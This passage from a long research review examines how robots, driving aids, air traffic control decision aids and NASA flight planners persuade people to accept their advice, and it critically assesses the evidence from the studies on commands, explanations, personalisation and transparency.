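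But yielding also affects the next disagreement. In a second experiment, 43 people did the task repeatedly with a robot that could yield. Those who had refused to switch trusted the robot more after it yielded, yet only 13% of them switched when it tried again. They had also become more confident in their own ability to complete the task. People who trusted the robot more at the outset had been more likely to switch, but the later increase in trust didn't have much effect on acceptance.

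In a third experiment, 58 people did the table task and then met the robot in a hallway, where the two had to pass on opposite sides. Among people who had refused to switch in the first task, 79% refused again. Some explained that they had learned to wait, and one expected that "HERB would eventually figure it out and move in the opposite direction". People who had switched in the first task split evenly in the second. Because α depends partly on how the robot has behaved before, a planner that treats each task separately does not account for the fact that yielding in one task can teach people to hold out in the next.

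### The command moved everyone

For the main experiment on speech, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $0.50 each. They excluded people who already preferred the robot's position, failed an attention check or gave incomplete data. That left 151 people, whom they had randomly assigned to the three policies.

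The share of participants who switched to the better position was 60% with the silent robot, 79% with the statement policy, and 100% with the command policy. The command policy's rate was statistically significantly higher than each of the other two, but the statement policy's rate was not significantly higher than the silent robot's.

These percentages compare policies, and many participants never heard the robot speak because they switched after the first disagreement. Speaking also gives a stubborn partner an extra turn to change her mind, which may account for some of the gain over the silent robot. But the extra turn can't easily explain why the command did better than the statement.

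Participants also rated their agreement with "The robot is trustworthy" on a five-point scale. Average ratings under the command and action-only policies were equivalent, defined here as within half a point of each other. The test did not show equivalence between the statement and action-only policies, and Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the statement failed to preserve trust. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to show that two averages are close does not show that they differ.

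The comments help explain the results. People who had heard the command often came up with their own reason for it. One wrote that the robot "wanted to see the doorway", which was roughly the real reason. Others thought turning the table was easier for them than for the robot. The statement irritated some people. "He thinks that he knows better than me," one wrote, while another wondered whether the experimenters had programmed the robot to oppose them.

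### A reason that people could use

To test whether "I think" had made the robot sound unsure, Nikolaidis and colleagues gave another 52 people a robot that said "I know the best way of doing the task." Of these people, 90% switched, but the improvement over 79% was not statistically significant. People still doubted the claim, and one commented that the robot was wrong.

The extended version adds a test of a more informative sentence, again with 52 people: "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera." This time 94% switched, significantly more than with the original statement (*p* = 0.024). One participant had preferred the other position "before knowing that the robot had a forward facing camera".

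| What the robot could say | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task." | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task." | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera." | 94% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise." | 100% |

The first experiment included no real explanation, so it cannot show that commands work better than explanations. When the robot later gave a concrete reason, only three of the 52 people held out. The extended version does not report a direct test of the concrete reason against the command, and with so few people holding out, a modest difference between them would be hard to detect.

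The evidence that the reason itself persuaded people is also fairly weak. Five people resisted the firmer claim and three resisted the concrete reason, a difference of two people, although only the concrete reason had a statistically significant effect. Both follow-ups also reused the original statement group for comparison instead of running a new one at the same time. Participants' comments are better evidence, because some said that learning about the camera had changed their minds.

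Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people resisted the vague statements because they couldn't verify them. That may be part of the reason, but the participants saw only a video, so they couldn't verify the camera either. The sentence about the camera did give them a reason for the robot's preference that they could think through. If the robot sees through a camera on its front, it makes sense for it to face the door. "I know the best way" gives a partner no such reason and also implies that she doesn't know the best way herself.

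### The robot was always right

Everyone in the analysis initially preferred the worse position, and the robot always favoured the better one. The percentages therefore estimate *a*, the share of right advice that people accept, but not *b*, the share of wrong advice that they accept. Everyone might have followed the command just as readily if the robot had been wrong.

Nikolaidis and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were willing to follow an emergency guide robot during a simulated fire alarm, including some who had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. They suggest that people may defer to a robot that appears to be in charge, and a command could create that impression. The wider evidence on robot authority is mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews experiments on compliance, including one in which people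 were more influenced by whichever teammate had authority, human or robot, and another in which they complied more with a robot that had no authority.

A concrete reason should be safer than a command when the robot is wrong, because a partner who can see that something is blocking the camera has grounds to refuse. The table study didn't test this. A drone experiment does show that the sentences that raise compliance most don't always give people the most information to judge.

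In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues had 91 people search a maze for buried treasure in a computer game. Drones scanned the maze with imperfect sensors and recommended where to dig. When a recommendation changed enough to surprise the player, some players read a claim about results, such as how many moves the new and old paths would take to reach a treasure. Others saw a map of the probabilities behind the recommendation, and a control group saw no justification.

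| | Claim about results | Probabilities on the map | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the drones' advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Trust in the drones (out of 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The claims about results raised compliance even though players couldn't easily check them, which suggests that a message can persuade without being verifiable. Specific forecasts may persuade people when general boasts don't. Compared with players who read the claims, players who saw the probabilities took longer over their moves and trusted the drones more, but followed the advice less often.

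The drones gave good advice, so players who obeyed more found more treasure. Luebbers and colleagues warn that the same claims would cause overreliance if the advice were poor. They recommend that the robot give forecasts of results when it is more competent than the person, and the underlying evidence when the person is more competent. That is sensible, but it requires designers to know in advance who is likely to be right. The experiment also didn't include an incompetent robot.

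### Clicking a button for fifty cents

Giving way to the robot was also easy in the table task, because participants could switch with one click and the table would end up outside the room whichever way it faced. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites research in which people followed a robot's advice mainly when they thought little depended on it. If that holds generally, people would comply less when they had to lift something heavy or answer for damage.

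The use of video may matter less. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports two experiments in which a coach urged participants to keep practising a visual search task after they had asked to stop. They complied with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, though less than with a human one. In the first experiment, the coach was either in the room or on live video, and physical presence had only a weak effect. This result may not apply to the table study, which involved giving up one's own plan rather than continuing a tedious task, and used prepared clips of a robot that couldn't bump into participants.

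### A car that announces its braking

Driving research seems to favour giving reasons. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Each student heard one of three voice messages or none. "Car is braking" described the action, "Obstacle ahead" gave the reason, and "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" gave both.

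Students who heard only that the car was braking drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.8 times. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove best, averaging 1.1. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing. So the claim that reasons improve driving holds only in comparison with "Car is braking", a message that may have made drivers feel that the car was in charge. The evidence is also thin, because each group had only 16 students and only one of six measures of safe driving showed a significant effect.

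The students felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both parts, even though they drove most safely when they heard both. Koo and colleagues suspect that the combined message was too much to take in at once. They also report that messages containing a reason increased "machine acceptance", a rating of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car seemed, but they did not measure how often drivers overrode the brakes. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, reports four experiments, two of them in real cars on public roads. Drivers strongly preferred to know what the car was doing, but too much information overwhelmed them.

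The car and table studies conflict less than they seem to. "Car is braking" reports what the machine is doing, while "Let's rotate the table clockwise" asks the person to do something, so the poor result for the first is not evidence against the second. The driver can also usually confirm the car's reason for braking by seeing the obstacle. She presumably wants to avoid hitting it, so the message mainly explains an action she would have chosen herself. The table study's participants had a different plan from the robot's, and the robot had to persuade them to abandon it.

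When people can check a robot's reason, a wrong one can also make them trust the robot less. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), incorrect explanations made people less willing to rely on an automated car and less confident in its driving, although the car drove equally well. This reaction makes sense if the wrong explanation shows that the car has misread the road. But if only the software that produces the explanations is at fault, the error leads people to reject a car that is driving correctly.

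## Air traffic controllers and machine advice unlike their own

A pilot who gets a collision warning has seconds to respond, but controllers usually deal with converging aircraft minutes earlier. They have time to compare plans, and several may work. A controller may therefore reject a machine's advice only because she would have solved the problem differently.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their partners have spent more than a decade testing whether controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles their own solutions. They call this resemblance strategic conformance. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines it as how closely a decision aid's apparent problem-solving style matches the operator's.

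### Many safe ways to separate two aircraft

Controllers must keep cruising aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will breach both limits at once. A controller can resolve the conflict by changing the heading, altitude or speed of one or both aircraft.

Suppose two aircraft are flying at right angles to each other, at the same height and at 480 knots, and will reach the same point in five minutes. Each is 40 nautical miles from that point, so they are 56.6 miles apart. If the controller turns one of them by an angle θ and both then fly straight, the closest they come to each other is

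Closest distance = 56.6 × sin(θ/2)

A 10° turn leaves 4.9 miles, which is slightly too little. A 15° turn leaves 7.4 miles and a 20° turn leaves 9.8. The distance is the same whichever aircraft turns, and whether it turns left or right, so the controller has four 15° turns that are equally safe by this measure. She also has to choose a margin, because the 20° turn leaves more room for error but takes the aircraft further off its route.

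Controllers differ in how they resolve conflicts between aircraft. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviewed 16 papers, some of which found that controllers mostly change headings and others that they prefer to change altitudes. Their choices depend on the geometry of the conflict, the local airspace and whether they want to give a flight a more direct route. Some controllers nearly always use the same method, while others vary theirs.

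### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Earlier projects tried to build software that solved conflicts as a person would, but they could not guarantee that its solutions matched those of the controller using it. MUFASA, a European research project, avoided this problem by only pretending to use such software.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand. Two weeks later they handled the same traffic with what they believed was an automated aid. The experimenters had disguised the traffic by rotating the map and renaming the points where aircraft left the sector. Half of the aid's proposals were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's solutions, which were also safe but moved a different aircraft, or moved the same aircraft in a different way or direction. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised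 the replays.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) reported in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* that controllers accepted their own solutions more often than different ones, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. The table gives the figures from Westin's thesis. The agreement ratings are standardised, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
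|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Traffic level affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was, with controllers accepting 74.6% of proposals in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, some acceptances in heavy traffic are weak evidence of what the controllers thought of the proposals.

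It made no detectable difference whether the aid needed the controller's approval or acted unless the controller vetoed its proposal, probably because controllers nearly always answered within the 15 seconds allowed.

The experimenters correctly told the controllers that every proposal would resolve its conflict, though it might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. The gap of 18 percentage points therefore shows how controllers choose between workable plans. It does not show whether they would also accept an unsafe plan more readily if it looked like one of their own.

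The researchers were most surprised by how often controllers rejected replays of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or 23.8%. Westin's thesis gives the number as 64, or 25%.

### Why controllers might reject themselves

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested three possible causes. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might be biased against advice from a machine or from anyone, or the display might not have helped them understand the proposal. The 14 participants were five experienced controllers and nine trainees, all Swedish.

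To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same right-angle conflict four times by hand. How consistent the controllers looked depended on how the researchers described a solution. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. But 11 were consistent about where the turned aircraft would pass. Seven always sent it behind the other aircraft, and four always sent it in front.

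Replaying a controller's solutions to copy her style can reproduce details she doesn't care about. If she always sends one aircraft behind the other but doesn't mind which, a replay would still copy which one she turned. Asking controllers what they prefer may not help much either. Seven of the 14 always sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, yet nobody named that as their preferred solution in the questionnaire, and four named the opposite.

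Westin and colleagues conclude that inconsistency could explain why the Irish controllers rejected their own solutions. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the Swedish participants were different people, and the paper does not report whether the less consistent among them rejected more of their own solutions.

The experiment was too small, and produced too few rejections, to show whether controllers were biased against machines or whether matching a controller's style had any effect. The five experienced controllers received some proposals labelled as a controller's and others labelled as automation's, and they accepted 19 of 20. A technical fault also lost part of one controller's data, leaving complete data from only four.

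The controllers' ratings do hint at a bias. They rated solutions labelled as human as more like their own and slightly safer, although the solutions were the same under both labels. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance may have been too crude a measure to reveal their doubts.

The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. The simpler one showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed. The richer one showed safe combinations of heading and speed, and made it easier to see which other aircraft was in the way. Trainees said the richer display helped them understand the reasons for a solution, but they accepted proposals equally often with both. Neither display told them why the aid had picked one safe solution over another, so the comparison tested a better view of the traffic rather than an explanation.

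The trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 that matched a colleague's (66.7%). The difference is in the same direction as in MUFASA, but it amounts to two proposals and was not statistically significant.

### Advice that controllers could amend

MUFASA's controllers could only accept or reject each proposal. A controller who wanted to turn the aircraft five degrees further had to reject it, just like one who wanted a completely different plan. Some of the controllers who rejected their own solutions may have wanted only a small correction.

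The next project, MAHALO, let controllers accept part of a proposal. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe five possible responses to a proposed turn:

- **Accept:** carry out the turn as proposed.
- **Nudge:** turn the same aircraft in the same direction, but by a slightly different angle.
- **Adjust:** turn the same aircraft the other way.
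- **Change:** alter the same aircraft's height instead.
- **Reject:** discard the proposal, which also frees the controller to move the other aircraft.

This is a limited form of negotiation, because the controller can amend the proposal but the software does not respond. Only the Swedish participants could reject the proposal. The Italian participants, who did the experiment first, had to work with whichever aircraft the software had chosen.

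The researchers analysed data from 32 of the 34 controllers who took part, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received advice on two of those conflicts, scenarios A and B, in a simulator where software handled the routine work. Each controller saw each scenario nine times, once for each combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency.

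Personal advice was meant to match the individual controller. The researchers had planned to train a machine-learning model on each person's solutions, but they had too little data, so they based the advice on patterns in those solutions. For group advice, they trained a neural network on the solutions of many participants. Optimised advice came from software that had learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of the controllers' habits.

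If controllers simply preferred advice like their own, they should have accepted personal advice most readily everywhere. The table shows what they did.

| | Mostly accepted as given | Often amended |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, scenario B | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal | Optimised, group |
| Sweden, scenario B | Personal, group | Optimised |

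The size of the amendments followed a similar pattern. In Italy's scenario A, controllers changed the planned separation between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In Sweden's scenario A, the averages were 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice.

The Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice was. The personal advice in that scenario therefore seems not to have matched the person, which makes the result weaker evidence against strategic conformance. Westin and colleagues note that they had only six examples of how each controller solved each conflict. A few controllers did the same thing every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much distance they left.

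"Optimised" also meant different things in the two countries, because the researchers had given the software different options. In Italy the optimised advice proposed a small, early turn and aimed for a separation of about 7 miles, while in Sweden it waited longer and aimed for about 10.5. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether controllers generally prefer personal or optimised advice. The results make more sense if controllers responded to how close each proposal came to what they wanted, whichever model had produced it.

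### How showing more could lower acceptance

At MAHALO's lowest level of transparency, controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings. The highest level added a text explanation that included the software's target separation.

Transparency had no significant main effect on controllers' responses, meaning no consistent effect across the three kinds of advice. The researchers had expected controllers to respond better to more transparent advice, but the data leaned slightly towards a worse response. The effect may have depended on the kind of advice. In Italy's scenario B, controllers agreed more with group advice as transparency increased, but less with personal and optimised advice.

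Westin and colleagues suggest that showing controllers the target separation let them see that it differed from the one they preferred. In the earlier example, a controller who likes to leave 7 miles between the two aircraft would turn one of them by about 14°, while software aiming for 10.5 miles would turn it by about 21°. A line showing a 21° turn on a radar screen might look reasonable to her. If she also reads in the text that the target is 10.5 miles, she can see that the aircraft will fly further out of its way than she thinks necessary, and she reduces the turn.

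To examine this, the researchers split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice's target. In Italy's scenario B, with the text explanation, the median controller in the closer half did not change the planned separation, and the median controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. The closer half also accepted the advice more fully. At the lower levels of transparency, the differences were in the same direction but not significant, as one would expect if the text revealed the mismatch.

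The account fits these results, but the evidence for it is exploratory. The researchers chose the split after noticing that controllers' preferred separations fell into two clusters, and each half had only seven or nine people. If they compared the halves on all seven measures, at every level of transparency and in both scenarios at both sites, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance alone. They report 11 significant results, one of which was in the opposite direction.

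If the account is right, the lower acceptance doesn't count against transparency, because the text helped controllers notice something they cared about. Westin and colleagues similarly argue that transparency should help operators judge whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding need not lead to more agreement. However, MAHALO can't show whether the controllers' amendments improved the outcome, because it had no agreed standard for the best separation above the legal minimum.

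### When controllers want reasons

MAHALO's text described the software's goal to controllers but gave no reason why it was better than their own plans. The researchers recommend that future systems explain this, but interviews with controllers suggest that many would not want to read such an explanation while working.

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed controllers from four countries to imagine variations of a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing the height of another. In the variation where the proposal matched the controller's own assessment, all eight would accept it. Seven wanted no explanation, and the eighth wanted one available on demand.

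When controllers thought a simple turn would be enough, most would reject the proposal, and only half wanted an explanation. One said, "mostly if I reject [the advisory], I don't need explanation". Another thought an explanation could completely change their decision, particularly if the AI had noticed something they had missed. Explanations could therefore do the most good when controllers disagree with the AI, but some would already have made up their minds. Controllers wanted explanations most for work away from live traffic. All eight wanted them for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor.

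These eight people were predicting their own behavior, but the results of a study with working displays are consistent with their predictions. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) showed 21 experts and students solutions computed by an algorithm. One display showed only the solution, a second added a map of the safe and unsafe paths the algorithm had explored, and a third was a storyboard that included a less efficient alternative. All the experts preferred the solution-only display, mainly because it let them decide faster.

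The experts tended to assume that their own solution was best and to ask whether the algorithm's could beat it. Some doubted that it could because they liked to move several aircraft a little, so that no single flight had a long delay, while the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. One controller was reluctant to carry out somebody else's plan because he might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong. That is a sensible reason to prefer a familiar plan to an unfamiliar one that looks equally safe, since the controller has to manage whatever happens next.

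Students treated the algorithm's solution and their own as equals, and more often doubted themselves when the two differed. Experts may therefore be more likely to reject good advice, and students to accept bad advice, but Hurter and colleagues did not test this with wrong advice.

An explanation can also help by exposing a mistake. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector, with a display showing which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. Hawk treated one aircraft as a concern because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, and judged Hawk too cautious. Tailoring the advice to the controller's style would not have revealed this disagreement, because it was about the traffic itself.

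### Easy to accept, but is it useful?

If the software proposes exactly what the controller was about to do, she will probably accept it. Acceptance would be high, but the software would have added nothing to her judgment. It would also copy her mistakes, as the 2015 follow-up acknowledges.

Advice that matches a controller's own solution can still save effort. MUFASA's controllers responded about a second faster when the proposed solution was their own, and a controller who rejects a proposal has to solve the conflict herself after spending time considering it. But the evidence that matching advice reduces workload is limited. In MAHALO, the kind of advice significantly affected workload ratings in only one of the four combinations of country and scenario.

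The case for matching is strongest when several solutions are equally good. If four different 15° turns leave the same separation and cause similar delays, the software may as well propose the one the controller would choose, because she will understand it at once. The objection matters more when her usual solution is worse than another one, because the software can then match her preference only by proposing the worse solution.

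One compromise is to score each possible solution on both counts:

Score = *w* × match with the controller + (1 − *w*) × efficiency

The weight *w* runs from 0, which ignores the controller's habits, to 1, which ignores efficiency. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment by Guleria and colleagues that used this approach. Controllers most liked the solution closest to their own habits, followed closely by the compromise, and least liked the most efficient one. This suggests that software can move some way from a controller's habits without losing much of her support.

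The survey also concludes that individually personalised advice tends to achieve the highest acceptance. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Two of the papers it relies on report the same MUFASA experiment, the difference among the Swedish trainees was not significant, and MAHALO's results were mixed. Personalisation also requires a lot of data. Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts to model just two controllers, and the models could only predict turns.

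In a comparison of those two controllers, the more experienced one was highly consistent and accepted the other's solutions only when they looked identical to his or her own. The less experienced one was more flexible and sometimes adopted the other's approach when it seemed more efficient. Two controllers are too few to generalize from, but if the pattern holds, the most consistent controllers, whose style is easiest to copy, are also the least likely to accept solutions that differ from their own.

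It also helps if controllers work alike, because they hand sectors over to one another, and the one taking over has to understand what the other was doing and why. Software that reinforced each controller's personal style could make that harder.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn proposed in 2015 that the software could imitate each controller at first, then gradually introduce better solutions as the controller grew used to it. Controllers may need to use a new system before they trust it, but may be unwilling to use it until then. None of these experiments followed controllers for long enough to test the idea.

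Westin warns that personalisation can also affect acceptance and trust independently of how well a system performs. A controller who has spent months accepting her own solutions from the software has learned that it can imitate her, but much less about whether it is right when it disagrees with her. She needs to know this once it stops imitating her.

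## Flight planners that answer operators' questions

The controllers in MAHALO could adjust a proposed turn by a few degrees, but the software could not respond. The US space agency NASA, which also does aviation research, built a flight planner that can. If the operator tells it that something else matters more, it recalculates and may propose a different airport.

The planner is for aircraft that can't land where they intended because of problems such as a storm, a failed system or a sick passenger. The first version, the Emergency Landing Planner (2007–2012), was a cockpit aid for serious emergencies such as fires and physical damage. Its successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (2013–2017), was for an operator on the ground looking after many aircraft. NASA developed it while studying whether airliners could fly with smaller crews. Despite its name, it only makes recommendations.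 Both versions search for routes and score them with formulas that engineers wrote, so neither is a learning system.

### How the planner ranks airports

Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, describe the method. The original planner considers every runway within 150 miles, treats bad weather and high ground as obstacles, and searches for a path to each runway. It then estimates the risk of each path and lists the options in order, all in under ten seconds. For one leg of a route, the formula is

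Chance of success = (*f* × *g*ˢ)ᴰ

Here *f* is the chance of getting safely through one nautical mile of stable flight, *g* is the same for a mile of light weather, S is the severity of the weather and D is the distance in nautical miles. If *f* is 0.9999 and *g* is 0.999, a 50-mile leg through weather of severity 2 has a 90% chance of success, while a 150-mile detour through clear air (severity 0) has a 98.5% chance. The planner would therefore prefer the detour, even though it is three times as long.

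The planner assesses a runway by multiplying five factors for length, width, surface, landing speed and crosswind. No factor can exceed 1, so a very long runway cannot make up for a dangerous crosswind. But in an earlier simulator study, many pilots preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and winds, and those who chose worse options for the sake of a longer runway tended to crash. The planner's displays had not made the risk obvious, so researchers tested clearer ones.

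### Adding a success estimate, then reasons

Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, had 12 commercial pilots work through six diversions on prepared slides, with no time limit. Each pilot used three interfaces:

- **Plain:** the weather, runway, route and facilities for each airport.
- **Estimate:** the same, plus the planner's estimate of success, such as a 34% chance of landing at the first attempt. The other 66% includes having to go around and try again, so it is not the chance of a crash.
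- **Reasons:** the same again, plus a short explanation, such as "The landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing."

Trust ratings rose with each addition, but only the difference between the plain interface and the one with reasons was statistically significant. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons.

As the first of two measures of agreement, the researchers asked the pilots to rate how safe each option was. These ratings came closer to the planner's as the interface showed more, and the difference between the plain interface and the one with reasons was again significant. But agreement stayed low overall, partly because pilots judged safety by what they thought they could fly themselves.

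The pilots also ranked the airports from first to fifth choice, using everything they knew. In three scenarios, the planner had all the relevant information. In the other three, it lacked something the pilots knew, such as a passenger's illness. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last row compares the pilots' rankings with a consensus ranking that the researchers made by combining them all.

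| | Plain | Estimate | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with planner, planner fully informed | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Match with planner, planner missing information | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Match with other pilots, planner missing information | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The researchers shuffled the planner's list, so pilots using the plain interface couldn't see which airport it preferred. The first column therefore shows how much they would have agreed with it anyway. Adding the estimate raised agreement only when the planner was fully informed. With reasons, pilots also agreed more when the planner was missing something important, and they moved away from their colleagues' consensus.

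Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing. If so, the reasons led pilots to accept bad advice as well as good, while the estimate mostly helped them accept good advice. This is a hypothesis, because the differences between interfaces were not significant for rankings, and each pilot saw only two scenarios with each interface. The consensus is also not an independent standard of correctness.

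### Six aircraft to land at once

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues repeated the comparison in a realistic simulation of a ground station (*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*). Twelve airline pilots acted as dispatchers with authority to divert aircraft. Each handled six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft to land in each scenario, for a total of 432 decisions. The best airport offered an 80–100% chance of landing at the first attempt for half the aircraft, but only a 40–65% chance for the rest.

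Another paper reports trust results from a high-fidelity study with 13 pilots. Sadler and colleagues note that it analysed data from the study described above, so it does not independently confirm the findings.

Trust was again lowest with the plain interface and highest with the one that gave reasons, and the effect was significant. The station's logs show that, before deciding, pilots checked the weather report or landing chart behind a recommendation 61–65% of the time with the plain interface and 28–44% of the time with the other two. The table shows how often they looked into other airports.

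| | Plain | Estimate | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

When pilots could see that a landing was low-risk, they spent less time looking for a better airport, but they kept looking when the estimated risk was high. This was a reasonable use of limited time, although by the planner's calculations there was never a better airport. Pilots seem to have believed the planner's estimates without being sure that it had found the best option.

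Trust was highest when pilots were given reasons. The estimate, a single number, changed how they checked, and reasons made no further detectable difference to their checking.

Pilots chose the recommended runway 73–95% of the time, and did so less often for high-risk aircraft. According to the paper's abstract, this agreement rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. The study had only 12 pilots and agreement was already high, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

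Less checking saves time, but it is safe only if the estimates are sound. The planner always recommended the airport it rated best, and the experiment had no independent measure of whether that rating was right, so it can't show whether pilots who checked less would have missed the planner's mistakes.

### Asking "why?", "what if?" and "A or B?"

Pilots in these experiments could read the planner's reasons, and in the ground station they could ask it to assess another airport. But they couldn't change its priorities. Lachter and colleagues wanted to allow a two-way exchange, which they call negotiation. In their design, the operator can ask the agent "Why?", "What if?" or "A v. B", and it replies with alternatives, expected outcomes, its reasoning and its confidence.

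This was a plan for agents in general, and the ground station they tested offered simpler tools for much the same purposes. A table compared airports factor by factor, which helped answer "why?" and "A or B?". To answer "what if?", the operator used sliders to change each factor's weight, then reran the planner.

The operator followed up to 30 aircraft. A list in the centre of the station showed each one's route, arrival time and number of people aboard, and used colours to show how urgent any problem was. A map showed the aircraft and the weather. When the planner recommended an airport, a window on the map showed the airport's weather report, runway details and the reasons for its risk rating.

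To start a diversion, the operator chose one of 13 "plays", or plans prepared for particular situations. A play set the planner's initial weights and brought up a checklist that divided the work between the operator and the automation. Lachter and colleagues argue that plays move negotiation to a time when people are under less pressure. The rule that pilots must obey TCAS has a similar advantage.

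The researchers acknowledge that two-way exchange may not suit urgent situations, or automation without a clear structure, such as neural networks. Sliders work here because the planner scores separate factors that an operator understands, such as distance to a hospital. A neural network may have no part that corresponds to such a factor.

### Cheyenne or Denver

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues give the example of a medical emergency. The operator selects the medical play, which gives extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time. The planner proposes Cheyenne, which has a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is further from the airport.

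The operator may think that landing soon matters more. She can then raise the weight on arrival time and run the planner again. To see how this could change the answer, suppose that the planner used only these two factors and gave the airports the scores below. (The numbers are invented, and the real planner also considers matters such as risk, fuel and weather.)

| | Medical score | Arrival score | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
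|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Denver | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The top-ranked airport is Cheyenne with the play's original weights and Denver with the operator's. The ranking changes when the medical weight falls below about 0.43, so the operator can also see how strongly she would have to favour an early landing for Denver to become the better choice. If she and the planner reach the same choice of airport, she sends the route to the aircraft's pilot, who asks air traffic control for approval.

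This is closer to negotiation than nudging a turn is, because the operator changes what the proposal is based on and receives a new proposal. But the planner has no preferences of its own. It will recalculate with any weights she chooses, so she can keep moving the sliders until it recommends what she already wanted.

The sliders can also make a factual question look like a matter of priorities. The patient needs the shortest total time to treatment. If Denver is eight minutes closer by air but its hospital is 15 minutes further by road, Cheyenne is seven minutes faster, however much the operator values an early landing. Adding the flight and road times would settle the dispute better than changing the weights.

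### Better ratings, but no evidence of better decisions

Four dispatchers and two pilots tried the station with and without the new tools. After about three and a half hours of training, they worked for 50 minutes in each condition and made about six diversions each time. Both versions included the planner's ranked recommendations and the window with its reasons. The experiment tested the table, sliders, plays and electronic checklist together, so it can't isolate the sliders' effect.

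All six participants preferred the station with the tools. The table gives their average ratings out of 9 for three other questions.

| | With tools | Without tools | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that their own diversions were appropriate | 7.8 | 6.3 | 0.01 |
| The planner's recommendations were acceptable | 6.7 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.41 |

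Only the first difference, in participants' confidence in themselves, was statistically significant. They also rated their workload during the task lower with the tools (1.7 against 2.3), but this difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). One participant liked being able to compare their own decision with the computer's. Another thought the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted", and participants were reluctant to let it make diversion decisions for them.

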